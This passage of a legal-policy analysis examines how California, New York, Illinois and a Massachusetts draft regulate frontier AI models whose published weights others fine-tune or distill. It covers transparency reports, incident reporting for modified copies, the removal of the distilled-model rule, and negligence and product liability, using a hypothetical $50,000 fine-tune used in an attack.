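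The ban on misleading statements limits this freedom somewhat. If a company published a model's weights and called the catastrophic risk low because the model refused dangerous requests, while knowing that anyone could cheaply remove the refusals, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading. The company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

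The laws also limit the argument, often made by developers of open models, that a new release adds little danger because similar models are already available. They do not count a risk from information that a model provides if the information is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the information, but not a rival's open-weights model that provides it.

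A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. This duty applies to the developer that deploys the new version, so Meta would not have to write a report each time someone else uploaded a fine-tuned copy, and neither would the uploader unless it was already a frontier developer. If OpenAI fine-tuned and released another company's frontier model, it would probably owe a report even if the fine-tuning cost little, because the laws do not limit the duty to a developer's own models.

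Crowell & Moring point out that the Illinois act does not define "substantial" modification, and neither do the California and New York laws. All three require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is large enough to need a new report. One company might issue a report whenever fine-tuning improves a model's performance on biology tests, while another might wait for a new generation of the model.

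New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which particularly affects open weights. A company that sells access to its model could avoid the law by developing the model elsewhere and blocking customers in New York, but this would not work for a company that publishes weights, because someone in New York could run a copy without its knowledge.

### Reporting incidents with modified copies

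None of the three enacted laws states whether a developer must report a disaster involving a copy of its model that someone else has modified. Each requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but a company could argue that a copy fine-tuned by someone else is no longer its model.

The better reading is that the original developer must report the worst cases. A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and that risk can arise from the developer's decision to deploy the original model. For example, a group might fine-tune a published model and use it to make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. If the model was important to making the weapon, its release would have materially contributed to the deaths, and the incident would concern the original model as well as the modified copy.

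Governor Hochul seems to have read New York's law as requiring developers to report incidents involving models that others have modified. Her approval memo allowed those reports to describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, which would be unnecessary if developers did not have to report such incidents.

The chapter amendment did not write her remark into law. Its reporting rules require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, and they include no separate rule for modified models. This may make little difference in practice, because a developer can write in its description that it doesn't know how the model was changed and can amend the report later.

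New York's law includes a different protection, which California's lacks. Under this clause, nothing in the law prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Meta could therefore report an incident and still blame the person who modified the model, but the clause does not guarantee that a court will accept that argument.

The reporting duty is also lighter in practice for a company that publishes weights. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they learn enough to believe one has occurred. The reporting rules don't require developers to monitor copies on other people's computers. A company that runs its own model may find evidence of an attack in its records, whereas Meta might learn from the news that someone had used a published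 model in an attack.

The wording is less clear for smaller harms. "Unauthorized" modification of a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in even one injury. Fine-tuning a model is normally authorised if its licence allows modification. But if the licence prohibited weapons work and someone fine-tuned the model for that purpose, a regulator might call the modification unauthorised. Official guidance on this would help developers of open-weight models.

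### Distilled models

The original RAISE Act also counted distilled models as frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the normal threshold. The rule therefore covered models small by frontier standards that might have acquired dangerous abilities from a larger model.

The chapter amendment removed this rule, and neither California nor Illinois has one. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model remains a frontier model because its training compute total includes the original training run. A distilled model usually counts as a new model with its own, much smaller total. A company could keep its largest model private and release a distilled version with some of the same abilities without having to publish a transparency report for it.

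This favours companies that publish small models, but it is a weakness in the laws. If the distilled model could give expert-level help with a weapon, it would endanger the public as much as a larger model with the same ability. The $5 million rule was crude, but it addressed a way around the computing threshold.

### What Massachusetts might add

The Massachusetts provision, part of the Legislature's *Senate No. 3228* (2026), is still under negotiation. The 23 July draft has no separate rule for models that others have modified. It requires evaluations of "the developer's frontier models" and, like the wording in the other states, leaves unclear whether that includes other people's copies.

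Other Massachusetts proposals borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. *Senate No. 2630*, an earlier bill, used its definition of a critical safety incident, and *Amendment #166 to H5562*, a House proposal, used its definitions of "frontier developer" and "deploy". The Senate provision probably works the same way, so someone who fine-tuned a model cheaply would not become its developer.

The House proposal would have been stricter about incidents, because it counted any "unauthorized, deliberate, and malicious modification" of a frontier model's weights as one, even if nobody was hurt. A developer of open weights might have had to report every hostile fine-tune it discovered. The House did not include this provision in the bill it passed.

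The Senate draft has no rule on modified copies, but it would still affect open weights more than the enacted laws do. A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The outside evaluators would have to consider the developer's safeguards. For a model with published weights, the evaluators should give little credit to refusals that others can remove.

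Repeated evaluations could be especially informative for open models, because people keep finding new ways to improve a model after its release. But the company could not recall copies people had already downloaded, so the results would be harder to act on.

### The $50,000 fine-tune again

In the earlier example, a terrorist group spent $50,000 fine-tuning a published model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, then used it in an attack that killed thousands of people. The fine-tuning took roughly 1/2,800 of the computing power needed to qualify as a frontier developer under SB 53. The table assumes that the company is a large frontier developer, the model materially contributed to the attack, and the company has learned of it.

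| Text | Is the group a frontier developer? | Must the company report the attack? | Required outside checks on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Probably, within 15 days | None |
| New York, as amended | No | Probably, within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Probably, within 72 hours | Yearly audit |
| Massachusetts Senate draft | Probably not | Probably, but the final wording matters | Yearly audit, and an evaluation at least every 120 days |

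Under SB 1047, the state could have sought damages and a penalty if the company had released the model without reasonable care. The three enacted laws do not allow the state to bring such a claim for the deaths, and neither does the Massachusetts draft.

The state could still fine the company for breaking its own safety framework. If the framework promised to test the model with its safeguards removed and the company skipped those tests, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in any of the three states. If the framework never promised such tests, skipping them would not be a breach. The state would have to show that the company broke a promise or a disclosure rule, and carelessness alone would not be enough.

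### Liability under ordinary law

Victims could still sue under laws that existed before these bills. SB 53 does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the laws of New York and Illinois contain the same wording. The Illinois General Assembly and the New York State Senate both specified that their acts give victims no new right to sue, so a victim's family would have to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law.

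In a negligence case, the family would have to prove that the company owed the victims a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the deaths. Causation would be difficult to prove because someone else deliberately committed the attack. Courts often treat such a crime as breaking the chain of causation, but they may decide otherwise if the company's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime.

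The disclosure laws could help the family. If a company's published risk summary warned that fine-tuning could make its model useful for building weapons, the family could cite it as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger. A careful summary could also help the company by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly. An open-source licence that disclaims liability would do little to protect the company from victims who had never agreed to it.

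Product liability can apply when a defective product injures someone, even if the company was not careless. The law is unsettled on whether published model weights count as a product, particularly if the company gave them away. The company could also argue that the group had changed the product.

New York's courts have considered a similar problem with modified machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a machine's safety gate, and the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the resulting injury. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable guard because there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to be used without it. Meta could compare a model's refusals to the safety gate. A victim could reply that they are more like the removable guard, because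 anyone who publishes weights knows how easily refusals can be removed. Neither case involved a deliberate attack on strangers, so both are only rough guides.

### Does the question still concern Meta?

The treatment of modified models concerns Meta less than it did in 2024. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, but not those of Muse Spark, the leading model it released in April 2026. The company said then that it hoped to open-source later versions, and it may have published other weights since.

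As long as Meta keeps a model's weights private, it decides whether customers can modify the model through its services, so it could not argue that their changes were beyond its control.

People can keep modifying the Llama models that are already public, but those models appear to be below the computing threshold, so the three state laws probably do not cover a disaster involving a cheaply modified copy. The rules on modified copies would start to matter for Meta if it trained a model above the threshold and published the weights.
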